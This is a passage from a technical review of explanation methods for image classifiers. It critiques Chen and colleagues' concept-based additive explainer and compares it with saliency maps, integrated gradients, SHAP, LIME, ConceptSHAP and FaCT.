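The comparison slightly favours the explainer. A performer classifies the animal as present if its score is above 0, but for the explainer Chen and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy. They report that this threshold was close to 0 and justify the adjustment on the grounds that the explainer never trained on class labels. The adjustment is reasonable for measuring how much information the sum contains, but the figures are somewhat too high as an estimate of how well the explainer would do without it.

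Accuracy is also a poor measure of agreement between the two networks. With average accuracies of 95.4 and 95.6 percent, the performer and the explainer could disagree on up to 9 percent of the photographs if they never made the same mistake. The gap in accuracy was larger for some animals. For VGG-16, the explainer was 4 points less accurate than the performer on horses (95.2 against 99.2 percent) and 2.5 points more accurate on dogs (97.0 against 94.5 percent).

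Chen and colleagues suggest that an explainer can outperform its performer because distillation filters out unusual features and keeps the common ones. This would be welcome in an animal classifier, but it is a defect in an explainer, which is supposed to reproduce the performer's mistakes.

Comparing the scores themselves avoids this problem. In the preprint, the average relative deviation (the absolute residual as a share of the range of the performer's scores) was 3.9 to 4.6 percent for the four animal designs with the prior. It was 3.6 to 5.0 percent with distillation alone, so the prior worsened the fit little or not at all.

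The published paper adds another conditional entropy, H(ŷ|y), where y is the explainer's sum. Chen and colleagues compute it from the variance of the residual, and the reference value H(ŷ) from the variance of the performer's score. Both use the formula for a normal distribution, so one can reverse the calculation and obtain a more familiar quantity, the share of the score's variance that the explainer reproduces:

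explained share = 1 − σ²_residual/σ²_score = 1 − exp(−2·[H(ŷ) − H(ŷ|y)])

For AlexNet, the two entropies are 0.45 and −2.33. Their difference of 2.78 converts to an explained share of 99.6 percent. For the other three designs, the share is between 98.1 and 99.5 percent. Converting the entropy difference to a share assumes natural logarithms, but the scores don't have to follow a normal distribution.

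Shares this high are less remarkable than they seem if the images include photographs without the animal, as they do in the accuracy comparison. Suppose half the photographs show birds and have scores around 10, while the rest have scores around −10, with a standard deviation of 2 within each group. The total variance is 104, of which 100 comes from the difference between the groups. An explainer that output 10 for every bird and −10 for everything else would explain 96 percent of the variance without explaining any differences among the birds. The paper does not give a share calculated only from photographs of the animal, which would be more informative.

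The figures from the two versions are also difficult to reconcile. With 99.6 percent of the variance explained, the residual's standard deviation is about 6 percent of the score's. A standard deviation cannot exceed half the range, so the average residual should be at most about 3 percent of the range, but the preprint reports 4.6 percent for AlexNet. The explainers or the images may have changed between versions, or the residual may contain a constant offset, which would not affect the variance. The entropies may also use base-2 logarithms, which would lower AlexNet's explained share to 97.9 percent and remove the conflict.

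### How much of the face scores is left over

The face explainers leave considerably more unexplained. The last two columns again convert the published entropies, assuming natural logarithms:

| Target attribute | Performer's accuracy | Explainer's accuracy | Variance explained, with prior | Variance explained, distillation only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive | 81.5% | 76.8% | 59% | 71% |
| Heavy makeup | 92.3% | 90.0% | 78% | 93% |
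| Young | 88.3% | 85.0% | 73% | 72% |
| Male | 98.7% | 97.8% | 96% | 97% |

The average accuracy falls from 90.2 to 87.4 percent. For "attractive", the explainer reproduces only about three fifths of the variation in the score. That share would be 46 percent with base-2 logarithms. A bar chart of the 39 contributions therefore omits much of what makes one face's "attractive" score higher than another's. The sum of the contributions comes close to the performer's score only for "male".

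The prior presumably causes at least part of the shortfall in explained variance, although Chen and colleagues describe the unexplained part as information that the chosen concepts cannot represent. The distillation-only explainer uses the same 39 attributes and reproduces 71 percent of the variance for "attractive" and 93 percent for "heavy makeup", so 12 and 15 percentage points of the shortfall must have a cause other than the choice of concepts. The rest is probably also largely a failure of the explainer to find suitable weights, since image-specific weights can match almost any score.

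Chen and colleagues write that their method fits the score "a bit worse" than distillation alone because of the additional loss. The fit is worse for three of the four face attributes, and more than a bit worse for "heavy makeup". For "young" the two are practically equal. In the animal experiment, the explainers with the prior fit better, with a lower H(ŷ|y) for all four designs. On VGG-M, for example, they explain 98.8 percent of the variance, compared with 92.6 percent for the distillation-only explainers.

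An additional loss cannot improve the best possible fit to the training images, so the prior must have helped in some other way, perhaps by making the weights easier to learn or by keeping the explainer from overfitting. The paper's text does not mention this advantage of the method. The results show no sign of a trade-off between matching the score and following the prior for animals, but a clear one for "attractive" and "heavy makeup".

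### Two versions of the results

Some settings changed between the preprint and the published paper, which makes the results harder to combine. Both versions state that β was 10 for all animal explainers. Both also include the dog errors with a mean of 0.089, but the published paper labels them β = 25 and adds the row for β = 10. If the newer label is right, the best dog result used a different β from the other animal results, and the comparable dog figure is 0.100.

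For faces, where β went from 0.2 to 3000, the explainer's average accuracy rose from 85.9 to 87.4 percent, with the largest gain for "young" (82.0 to 85.0 percent). It is unclear whether the stronger prior caused this gain, because the published paper does not list the accuracy of a distillation-only explainer. In the preprint that explainer had reached 85.6 percent, so at β = 0.2 the prior made hardly any difference. Because β changed, the effective numbers of 23 and 25 attributes and the explained shares in the last table describe different sets of face explainers.

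Neither version reports repeated training runs. Many different weights fit the same scores, so two runs that start from different random parameters could produce explainers with similar sums but different contributions. Without repeated runs, it is hard to tell how much the explanations depend on chance, or whether small differences, such as 0.027 against 0.032 for the dog's torso, mean anything. The error for the eyes halved, which is less likely to be due to chance, but that result also comes from only one animal.

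The experiments also lack a comparison with fixed weights. Chen and colleagues chose image-specific weights because they expected a performer to rely on different parts in different photographs. But in the preprint's appendix they note that different images had similar explanations, and conclude that the CNN used similar parts to classify them. If so, a plain linear model with one weight per filter might reproduce the animal scores nearly as well, and its weights would be far easier to check.

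### No user tests or known replications

Chen and colleagues want people to use the explanations to diagnose a network. They argue that an explanation at odds with common sense usually points to a problem inside the network, but they did not test this with users. Researchers could do so by training one network on images of birds that always sit on branches and another on images of birds against varied backgrounds, then asking people to identify the faulty network from the explanations.

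This gap is common in the field. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) criticises research on such methods for focusing on new techniques and neglecting the choice of images and concepts. It also cites evidence that people prefer concept-based explanations to heat maps or example images because they resemble human reasoning. That supports the choice of named parts, although people can prefer a wrong explanation.

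No published study appears to have replicated the 2019 results or tested the method on newer designs such as vision transformers. Quanshi Zhang's group, the Lab for Interpretability and Theory-Driven Deep Learning, links to code for many of its papers on its website, but not for this one. A replication would therefore probably have to start from the paper's written description, which gives two values of β for faces.

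The same website lists the lack of true explanations to compare against as one of the main criticisms of the field. In an essay there, Zhang argues that methods should not count as fully correct if they are justified only on their own terms and cannot be used to verify one another. By that standard, H(c*|c) is weak evidence, and the removal test on dogs is stronger because it intervenes in the performer.

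## How this differs from saliency maps

Beside their pie charts, Chen and colleagues print heat maps made with Grad-CAM, a widely used kind of saliency map, and write that the heat maps prove the explanations correct. They also present their method as an advance on saliency maps, which they call qualitative. Judging either claim requires knowing what the numbers behind a saliency map are.

### From gradients to a heat map

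The simplest saliency map uses the gradient of the class score with respect to the pixels. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) compute this gradient from the score before the softmax, in a single backward pass. Each pixel has three gradients, one for each colour, and they keep the largest absolute value, so a pixel with gradients of 0.02, −0.05 and 0.01 gets 0.05. A bright spot marks a pixel where a small change would alter the score a lot. Because the sign is dropped, a viewer can't tell whether the change would raise or lower the score, and the values need not add up to the score.

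Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, start from the last convolutional layer, whose filters respond to larger things but whose maps still show where they respond. They average the gradient over each filter's map to get one weight w_i per filter, with the formula that Chen and colleagues later used for the filters' prior weights. They then multiply every activation by its filter's weight and add up the products of all filters at each position:

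L_hw = max(0, Σ_i w_i·x_hwi)

The maximum removes positions that count against the class. For a VGG network, the result is a 14 × 14 grid of values, which is then enlarged to the size of the photograph.

Grad-CAM and the prior therefore use the same products w_i·x_hwi and differ only in how they add them up. In this invented example, there are two filters and four positions:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Sum |
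|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head filter | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Torso filter | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Sum | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 8 |

The bottom row is the Grad-CAM map, and the right-hand column is a concept report that uses the prior weights instead of the explainer's. The map shows that position 3 matters most, but at position 2 it merges the head's point and the torso's point. The column shows that the torso matters more than the head, but not where either is.

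The opening figure of the 2019 paper shows the same contrast for a photograph of a real bird, with a Grad-CAM map next to the list that gives the torso 47.4 percent and the head 17.8 percent. In *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition*, Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025) call the two forms localization interpretability and semantic interpretability.

The row and the column both add up to 8, so the map is as quantitative as the list. In a network that averages each feature map and then applies one linear layer, the sum over all positions is exactly the class score, apart from a constant. In other networks, the sum approximates the score. Grad-CAM is qualitative in practice because it discards the negative values and shows viewers colours instead of numbers.

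### Saliency methods with a sum rule

Other saliency methods, such as SHAP, produce numbers that add up by design, but Chen and colleagues cite SHAP among the pixel-level methods they call qualitative.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced integrated gradients. The user chooses a baseline x′, usually a black image, and changes it step by step into the actual image x. The method averages the gradient of the output F over all these steps and multiplies it by the total change in the pixel:

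IG_i = (x_i − x′_i)·∫_0^1 ∂F(x′ + a·(x − x′))/∂x_i da

The sum rule, which they call completeness, is

Σ_i IG_i = F(x) − F(x′)

For F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. The gradient at the input is therefore 0, and a gradient map would show nothing. The gradient is 1 over the first half of the path from baseline to input and 0 over the second, so integrated gradients give 2 × 0.5 = 1, the full change in output.

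The amounts add up to the difference between the output and the baseline's output, so they account for the whole output only if the baseline's output is about zero. The additive explainer starts from the constant b instead. A reader can look at a black baseline image and judge whether it is a sensible reference, but can't do this with b, which is learned in training and doesn't correspond to any particular image.

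Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the score backwards through the network, using a rule at each layer to divide it among that layer's inputs. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues note in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) that, for ReLU networks without constant terms, a common version of this method is equivalent to multiplying each input by its gradient. These products add up to the score because doubling every input of such a network doubles its output. Sundararajan and colleagues object that relevance propagation can give different results for two networks with different internal structures, even if they produce the same output for every input.

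SHAP uses Shapley values. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) states its sum rule as

f(x) = φ_0 + Σ_i φ_i·x′_i

where x′_i is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is missing. The starting point φ_0 is the expected prediction when one knows none of the features, as *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values* (2022) explains. Three axioms single out the Shapley values as the only solution. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that this holds only after someone has fixed a value function, which defines the model's output when only some features are known. Hiding part of a photograph behind black or behind the average colour can lead to different values, and each set will obey the sum rule.

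### Two features, three answers

Methods that follow the sum rule can give different attributions even when they use the same baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x_1, x_2), the smaller of two values, whose output rises from 0 to 1 between a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3).

On the straight path from the baseline to the input, x_1 is always the smaller value, so integrated gradients credit it with everything. Shapley values instead average over the orders in which one can switch the features on. Whichever feature comes second raises the output from 0 to 1, so each gets half. An explainer with image-specific weights and b = 0 could match either answer, or credit the second feature alone:

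| Method | First feature | Second feature | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Explainer with weights 0 and 1/3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring one of the first two answers is somewhat subjective. They had argued that the straight path is the only one that treats interchangeable features alike, but *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that others have found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. The paper offers new sets of axioms that do single out integrated gradients. Completeness is not enough to do so, because every path from the baseline to the input satisfies it, as *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes.

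The contrast between "qualitative" and "quantitative" therefore does not separate pixel methods from concept methods. "Qualitative" describes gradient maps and the usual display of Grad-CAM fairly well, but for integrated gradients and SHAP it describes only the picture, since, as Adebayo and colleagues remark, a viewer usually cannot see that the values add up.

### LIME: a new additive model for every image

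LIME resembles the explainer more closely than the other saliency methods do, because it also fits an additive copy of the network. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, describe how it works. LIME divides the photograph into superpixels, which are patches of similar pixels, and creates many variants in which some patches are missing. It records the network's output for each variant and fits a linear model

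g(z) = β_0 + Σ_j β_j·z_j

where z_j is 1 if patch j is visible and 0 if it isn't. Variants close to the original count more in the fit. The coefficient β_j is then the amount credited to patch j.

LIME fits a new model for each photograph, whereas Chen and colleagues train one explainer for all of them. LIME's approach takes many runs of the network per explanation, but it determines the coefficients much better. With a photograph divided into 50 patches and 1,000 variants of it, LIME has 1,000 outputs from which to estimate 51 numbers. The explainer has one score per photograph from which to estimate up to 512 weights.

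LIME can reveal an interaction that the explainer would hide. Suppose the performer computes 6·beak·feathers, so the output is 6 if both features are visible and 0 otherwise. A linear fit to the four possible combinations, equally weighted, gives β_0 = −1.5 and a coefficient of 3 for each feature. It predicts 4.5 for the complete bird, and the 1.5 shortfall indicates that no fixed sum can reproduce the network. An explainer can choose weights that match the 6 exactly, which leaves no error to reveal the interaction.

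Garreau and von Luxburg study a version of LIME for tabular data and prove that the local error of its fit is in general above zero. For linear functions, they find that the fit's coefficients are proportional to the gradient. But an important feature can disappear from the explanation if a variant's influence falls with distance from the original at a poorly chosen rate. If influence falls very quickly, almost only the original counts and the fit becomes a constant. The same kind of fit can produce approximate SHAP values if the variants are weighted differently.

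| Method | Unit | What the amounts add up to | Second model | Where errors enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | Pixel | Nothing in particular | None | Gradient valid only for tiny changes |
| Grad-CAM | Cell of a coarse grid | The score, in some networks and before the cut at zero | None | Averaging of gradients |
| Integrated gradients | Pixel | Difference from the baseline's output | None | Choice of baseline and path |
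| Relevance propagation | Pixel | The score, under suitable rules | None | Rules for each layer |
| SHAP | Pixel or group of pixels | Difference from the expected output | None for exact values | Replacement of hidden features, sampling |
| LIME | Superpixel | Roughly the output | A linear model for each image | Size of the neighbourhood, poor fit |
| Additive explainer | Named concept | The score minus b and the residual | A network trained once | Detectors, names and learned weights |

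The explainer's particular strength is that it scores named concepts, such as a wing, instead of individual pixels. But its user has to trust a set of concept detectors and a 152-layer network, neither of which a gradient map needs. This difference in units is also smaller than the table suggests, because anyone with an outline of the wing can add up a saliency map's pixel values inside it.

### Checking maps against random networks

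A saliency map can satisfy a sum rule without reflecting what the network has learned. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and comparing the maps before and after. In a second test, they trained networks on randomly shuffled labels.

Gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed substantially and passed the test. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero during the backward pass, hardly changed as the weights became random. Neither did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. Their outputs resembled those of an edge detector, which uses no trained network. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The signs of its values became unrelated to the original ones almost at once, but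 a viewer could still make out the bird after several blocks of the network had random weights. The bird stayed visible because the method multiplies gradients by the input, and the shape of the input dominates the product.

Later work has qualified these results. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) confirmed that methods that don't modify the gradients respond to randomization. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome depends on the images and the task. Guided backpropagation also passed on purpose-built images with several objects, so the checks gave no reason to prefer plain gradients. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the test to a newer kind of image classifier and found that the maps changed a great deal under randomization. Passing shows only that a map depends on the trained weights,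 which is a minimum requirement.

Chen and colleagues report no such randomization check, and their animal explainers would fail its first step. An explainer takes the performer's last feature maps as input, and the concept scores come from the same maps. Randomizing only the layers after these maps would completely change the performer's score but leave every contribution unchanged. A fair test would require retraining the explainer on the new scores. Even then, the list of contributions might look plausible, because each one is a weight times a concept score, much as integrated gradients are a gradient times an input. Torso filters that respond strongly could receive a large share of the score even if the performer's final layers were random.

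### Do heat maps help people?

In their own studies, Selvaraju and colleagues found that Guided Grad-CAM maps helped untrained participants recognise the stronger of two networks, even when both made the same predictions. This is more evidence of practical use than the 2019 method has. But someone can choose the better network without being able to do the harder task of predicting what a network will do with the next photograph.

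The maps that helped viewers were of a kind that failed the randomization checks, so a map's usefulness doesn't show that it depends on the trained weights. Wan and colleagues caution that explanations can affect trust for better or worse, depending on their form.

Automatic evaluation has not settled which maps are best. In the tests described earlier, Picard and colleagues (2025) found that the ranking of the methods changed depending on what replaced the deleted pixels. Another common measure is whether a map locates the object. On a standard benchmark, the boxes derived from Grad-CAM were wrong for 56.5 percent of test images, compared with 61.1 percent for gradient maps. But if a network relied on the background, even a perfectly accurate map would score badly on this measure.

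### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ask in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* whether attributions can be used to answer simple questions about a model, such as whether its output rises or falls when one feature increases slightly. Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the amounts it assigns to the features add up to the model's output f(x) minus its average output over a baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the amount it would get if its own function were the whole model. Integrated gradients and SHAP satisfy both conditions.

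Suppose a user has to decide between two possible behaviours of the model near x, using only the attribution. Specificity is the probability of recognising the first behaviour when it is the true one, and sensitivity is the same for the second, each taken for the least favourable model. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip already achieves equality, with 0.5 for both.

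An attribution that satisfies completeness measures the total change in a model's output between the baseline and the input, so it doesn't show whether the output is rising or falling at the input. For example, if a model has one feature, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 10, the attribution must equal f(10) − f(0). Suppose one model's output rises steadily from 0 to 5, while another's rises from 0 to 7 at an input of 8 and then falls to 5. Both get an attribution of 5, although at 10 the first is rising and the second is falling.

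The theorem requires a class of models flexible enough to contain such pairs, and moderately large neural networks meet this condition. It describes the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks on eight datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing on almost every dataset. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some tabular datasets, but all the methods were close to guessing on images. The features in the image tests were single pixels, and questions about larger features, such as a whole wing, may be easier.

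The theorem does not formally apply to the additive explainer. The explainer isn't complete, because its sum leaves a residual and starts from b instead of an average output. It isn't linear either. If the performer computes y_1 + y_2 and the concept scores are 2 and 4, linearity with a baseline of zero requires contributions of 2 and 4, but an explainer may output 6 and 0. The explainer's contributions also depend on its training images and random starting weights, whereas the theorem assumes that the model, the baseline and the input determine the attribution. For faces, the concepts also aren't inputs that one could change separately.

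The theorem doesn't apply to the explainer because the explainer lacks the two properties, but this gives it no better guarantee. Two performers could still have the same feature maps and scores for every training image but react differently to small changes, and the distillation loss would be the same for both. Only the prior could differ, because it contains gradients. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradients reliably show whether a model is sensitive to sufficiently small changes. An explainer that preserves the gradients' proportions may therefore do better than guessing on such questions, but this would be due to the prior and not to the sum.

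Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users decide exactly what they want to know and then query the model directly. In one of their examples, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect, with over 90 percent sensitivity, whether a fairly smooth model reacts to a ten-pixel watermark.

### Grad-CAM as support for the concept report

The Grad-CAM heat maps beside the pie charts are weak support for the reported amounts, because they come from the performer and not from the explainer. In the table with two filters, the head received 3 points and the torso 5. If an explainer reported 5 for the head and 3 for the torso, the heat map would be the same, and a viewer would still see a bright bird next to a chart of bird parts.

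The agreement between the heat map and the chart is also partly built in, because Chen and colleagues trained the explainer towards weights calculated with the same formula as Grad-CAM's. The chart can also assign contributions only to body parts. A heat map could still contradict the chart, for instance if its brightest area were a branch. But a map that is bright on the bird does not confirm that the torso accounts for 47.4 percent.

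### What only one of the two can show

Saliency maps can highlight things that nobody thought to name. For a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, Sundararajan and colleagues found that integrated gradients highlighted pixels on the leaf as well as on the insect. A list of butterfly parts would not have included the leaf. The viewer still has to work out which property of the leaf matters, since its colour, veins and outline occupy the same pixels.

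Concepts can express properties that have no specific location in an image. In the face experiment, "not blurry" and "young" were among the main reasons for a high "attractive" score. Blur affects the whole photograph and age affects much of the face, so a saliency map could at most highlight a large area without showing which property was responsible. Absent features are even harder to show, because a map has no obvious place to mark a missing double chin.

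Contributions from named concepts are also easier to compare across photographs than heat maps are. You can average the contribution of "wing" over a thousand birds, or look for the photographs where it is unusually large. Averaging a thousand heat maps would mix wings, heads and sky, because the birds are in different positions.

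## Concept contributions calculated without a second network

Chen and colleagues trained an explainer because they had no formula for the concepts' weights. In many CNNs, however, the last step is linear, so each feature's contribution to a class score can be calculated from the network's own parameters. Several methods use this fact. Most still involve training, but usually only to find the concepts, and then calculate the weights from the network being explained.

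### Splitting a class's weight vector

Let a be the list of features that enters the last layer, and w_k the weights that this layer uses for class k. The score is then ŷ = w_k·a + b_k, where the dot stands for multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation*, write the weight vector as a sum of concept vectors q_i plus a remainder r:

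w_k = Σ_i s_i·q_i + r

Multiplying both sides by a gives the score as a sum of contributions:

ŷ = Σ_i s_i·(q_i·a) + r·a + b_k

The concept score is q_i·a, its weight is s_i, and the residual is r·a. Zhou and colleagues presented this decomposition at ECCV 2018, a year before the explainer appeared. The equation has the same form as the explainer's, but s_i depends only on the class, not on the image.

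The concepts are 660 objects and parts from Broden, a dataset of images in which they are outlined. For each concept, Zhou and colleagues train a linear classifier to detect it at individual positions in the feature maps. The classifier's weights, centred and scaled to length 1, become q_i. For each class, the method then adds one concept at a time, choosing whichever shrinks r the most. All s_i must be positive, because people find "not a sofa" harder to interpret than "sofa".

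For a photograph of a topiary garden, the explanation assigns 21.0 percent to "hedge", 7.6 to "palm", 6.6 to "tail", 5.7 to "brush", 5.2 to "sculpture", 4.5 to "sheep", 3.4 to "flower" and 46.0 to the residual. These percentages add up to 100, so the named concepts account for only about half of the total. The 2019 bird report does not show how much its named concepts account for. For a scene classifier based on ResNet-50, the mean residual was 65.9 percent. Zhou and colleagues conclude that their concepts do not explain most of the network's behaviour, and that even a very large dictionary might not explain all of it, because a network may rely on features for which people have no concept.

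In the earlier example, the score is 3x_1 + x_2, the concepts are x_1 and x_1 + x_2, and both features equal 2. This fit gives the correct contributions of 4 and 4, which the prior weights for faces did not give.

If a concept is missing from the dictionary, the residual does not capture all of its effect. With only the first concept in the dictionary, its best-fit weight is 3, so it gets 6 points instead of 4 and the residual is 2. With only the second, the best-fit weight is 2, so that concept gets all 8 points and this image has no residual. The weights are the same for every image, so this error can show up on other images. An image with features of 3 and 1 scores 10, but the second concept still gets 8, leaving a residual of 2.

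The 2019 face experiment seems well suited to this approach because, in a standard VGG-16, all 40 attribute scores are linear functions of the same final features. One could therefore fit the weight vector of "attractive" with those of the other 39 attributes and compare the residual with the explainer's. This would require solving only one small system of equations for all faces. Chen and colleagues did not report such a baseline. Their animal networks are less suitable because several layers separate the filters from the score. For networks like these, Zhou and colleagues split the averaged gradient from Grad-CAM instead of w_k. The weights then differ from image to image, and the sum is again only approximate.

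A broad dictionary can also reveal concepts that nobody would have put on a list of parts. A VGG-16 correctly recognised a crosswalk in one photograph, but "airplane" was among the main contributions. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the network may have been right for the wrong reasons. They also showed paid raters two explanations of the same prediction and asked which was more reasonable, collecting 200 ratings for each network and pair of methods. On average, raters preferred the concept explanations to Grad-CAM. However, the concept detectors make mistakes, with mean average precision ranging from 0.625 on AlexNet to 0.804 on ResNet-50, where 1 is perfect.

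*Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (2023) splits the features instead of the weights. It represents each concept as a set of directions and treats everything outside these sets as one further component. Every feature vector is then a unique sum of components φ^l, and the contribution of component l is φ^l·w. The contributions add up exactly to the score minus the constant. Because the last layer is linear, deleting φ^l from the features lowers the score by exactly φ^l·w. The explainer's contributions lack this meaning. The result holds only for changes to the final features; painting over a wing in the photograph, for example, may change several components at once.

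### Dividing accuracy instead of a score

ConceptSHAP answers a different question, namely how much each concept matters for a model's accuracy over a whole dataset. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, first measure whether a set of concepts is sufficient. They train a small network to convert the concept scores back into the model's features, pass these through the model's remaining layers and record the accuracy. The completeness score is

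η = (accuracy from concepts − accuracy of guessing) / (accuracy of the model − accuracy of guessing)

If the model is right in 90 percent of cases, guessing in 50 and the concepts in 80, η is 0.3/0.4, or 0.75.

ConceptSHAP then divides η among the concepts by their Shapley values. Each concept's share is the average amount it raises η over every order of adding the concepts, and the shares add up to the completeness of the full set.

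Yeh and colleagues give an example where any method that considers one concept at a time would fail. Suppose a model outputs 1 if exactly one of two independent concepts is present, and each is present half the time. Knowing only one of the concepts is no better than guessing, so η is 0, but knowing both gives an η of 1. Each concept therefore gets 0.5.

Such values can't replace the list for a single bird. *Instance-wise or Class-wise?* (2021) criticises ConceptSHAP and similar methods for explaining whole classes rather than individual images. High completeness is also weak evidence that the concepts are meaningful, because meaningless directions might be nearly complete too. Random concepts similarly worked well in post-hoc concept bottleneck models.

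### FaCT: a network whose score is a sum of concepts

All the methods so far explain a network built without regard to concepts. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) instead changes the network so that its class score is exactly a sum of concept contributions, even when many layers separate the concepts from the score. It does this with B-cos layers and a sparse autoencoder.

A B-cos layer has neither the constants nor the ReLU of an ordinary layer. Each of its units has a weight vector ŵ of length 1 and computes

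f(x) = (ŵ·x)·|cos(ŵ, x)|^(B−1)

The cosine is 1 if the input points in the same direction as ŵ and 0 if the two are at right angles, so a unit responds strongly only to inputs that match its weights. With B = 2, ŵ = (1, 0) and x = (3, 4), the product ŵ·x is 3, the cosine is 3/5, and the output is 1.8.

For any given input, the cosine factor is just a number, and one can attach it to the weights:

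f(x) = w̃(x)·x, with w̃(x) = |cos(ŵ, x)|^(B−1)·ŵ

In the example, w̃ is (0.6, 0). The layer is thus a linear map whose weights depend on the input. For a given input, the matrices of a stack of such layers multiply into a single matrix. No constants are left over, so the output is exactly this matrix times the input.

The sparse autoencoder supplies the concepts. It is a small network that learns to rewrite a feature vector F as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary:

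F ≈ F̆ = Σ_k u_k·v_k

Here v_k is the dictionary vector of concept k, and u_k is its activation, which is never negative. The dictionaries in FaCT have 8,192 or 16,384 entries, and in nearly all the final models at most 16 or 32 can be active at any one position of the feature map. The autoencoder learns from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, without concept labels. Training the autoencoder does not change the B-cos network.

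The autoencoder sits inside the network, and the later layers receive F̆ in place of F. Because those layers are B-cos layers, they act on F̆ as a linear map. If g_hw denotes the resulting weights of one class at position (h, w), then

ŷ = Σ_(h,w) g_hw·F̆_hw

Substituting the dictionary form of F̆ and collecting the terms by concept gives

ŷ = Σ_(h,w) g_hw·(Σ_k u_hwk·v_k) = Σ_k [Σ_(h,w) (g_hw·v_k)·u_hwk]

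The bracketed term is the contribution of concept k. Suppose a single position has two active concepts, v_1 = (1, 0) and v_2 = (1, 1), each with activation 2. Then F̆ is (4, 2), and if g is (0.5, 1), the score is 4. The first concept contributes 0.5·2 = 1 and the second 1.5·2 = 3.

The sum has no constant or residual. The autoencoder makes errors, so F̆ differs from F, but the later layers never receive the difference. An error in the dictionary therefore reduces the network's accuracy, whereas in the 2019 method it would have left part of the score unexplained.

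The layers before the autoencoder are also B-cos layers, so the same calculation divides each concept's activation among the pixels. This gives every concept a heat map whose values add up to its activation. With autoencoders at two depths, the calculation can also trace later concepts to earlier ones. In one example, an early "curve" concept contributes 2.9 percent of the activation of a later "wheel" concept.

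### What an exact sum leaves open

Even when contributions add up exactly to the output, other exact sums are possible. In the B-cos unit above, the second input value gets a contribution of 0·4 = 0. But setting that value to zero changes the input to (3, 0), which raises the cosine to 1 and the output from 1.8 to 3. The second value was therefore lowering the output, which its contribution does not show.

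Multiplying each input value by the unit's gradient gives another exact split, with 2.95 for the first value and −1.15 for the second, which also add up to 1.8. This works because doubling the input of a B-cos unit doubles its output. The first split has the advantage of coming from a fixed rule based on the weights that the network applies, whereas the explainer's split depends on how its training went. A contribution may still differ from the effect of removing the concept, so that effect has to be tested.

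### How FaCT performed

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues built versions of a ResNet-50, a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer with autoencoders at different depths. On ImageNet, the largest loss of accuracy was under 3 percent. This loss is measured against B-cos networks without an autoencoder, so it excludes any accuracy lost by using B-cos layers. Adding an autoencoder to the DenseNet increased the time to process 50,000 images from 104 seconds to between 108 and 112. Both ResNets and DenseNets have skip connections, which the method for training readable filters had to avoid.

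Parchami-Araghi and colleagues tested the contributions by deleting concepts in order of importance and recording how fast the score and the accuracy fell, using 8 photographs from each of 50 classes. Both fell faster when concepts were ranked by FaCT's contributions than when they were ranked by two approximate measures, gradient-based saliency and Sobol indices, especially in earlier layers. Sobol indices estimate importance by switching many random combinations of concepts on and off. With so many concepts, the researchers could run only 4 rounds of sampling, compared with the 32 that an earlier method used for its small sets of concepts. Even this took more than 32,000 runs per image. FaCT's advantage over Sobol indices may therefore be partly due to poor estimates, although the amount of computation needed for better estimates is a fair argument against using Sobol indices.

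In the early layers, accuracy collapsed after only a few concepts were deleted. These concepts were active in every image, and Parchami-Araghi and colleagues suspect that they represent the average feature vector. If so, they have much the same role as the constant b in the 2019 equation, except that they are listed as concepts. When these concepts were exempt from deletion, FaCT's contributions still gave the steepest falls in accuracy.

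In the user study, 38 volunteers rated how interpretable each concept was, from 1 to 5, based on the ten images that activated it most. The study covered 200 FaCT concepts and 60 single channels of a B-cos network, and the FaCT concepts received clearly higher ratings. Adding heat maps raised the ratings of early-layer concepts by about half a point on average, and one background pattern gained 3 points. However, the published breakdown of this effect covers only concepts that scored 2.5 or less without the maps. Concepts selected for low ratings tend to score higher with a second group of raters anyway, so the true gain may be smaller. The volunteers judged whether they could recognise a concept, but did not use contributions to predict or correct the network's behaviour.

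### What FaCT costs

FaCT cannot explain a CNN that is already in use. It needs B-cos layers, and it explains the network with the autoencoder inserted, which can change the network's predictions. In this respect it resembles self-explaining networks and other models designed to be interpretable.

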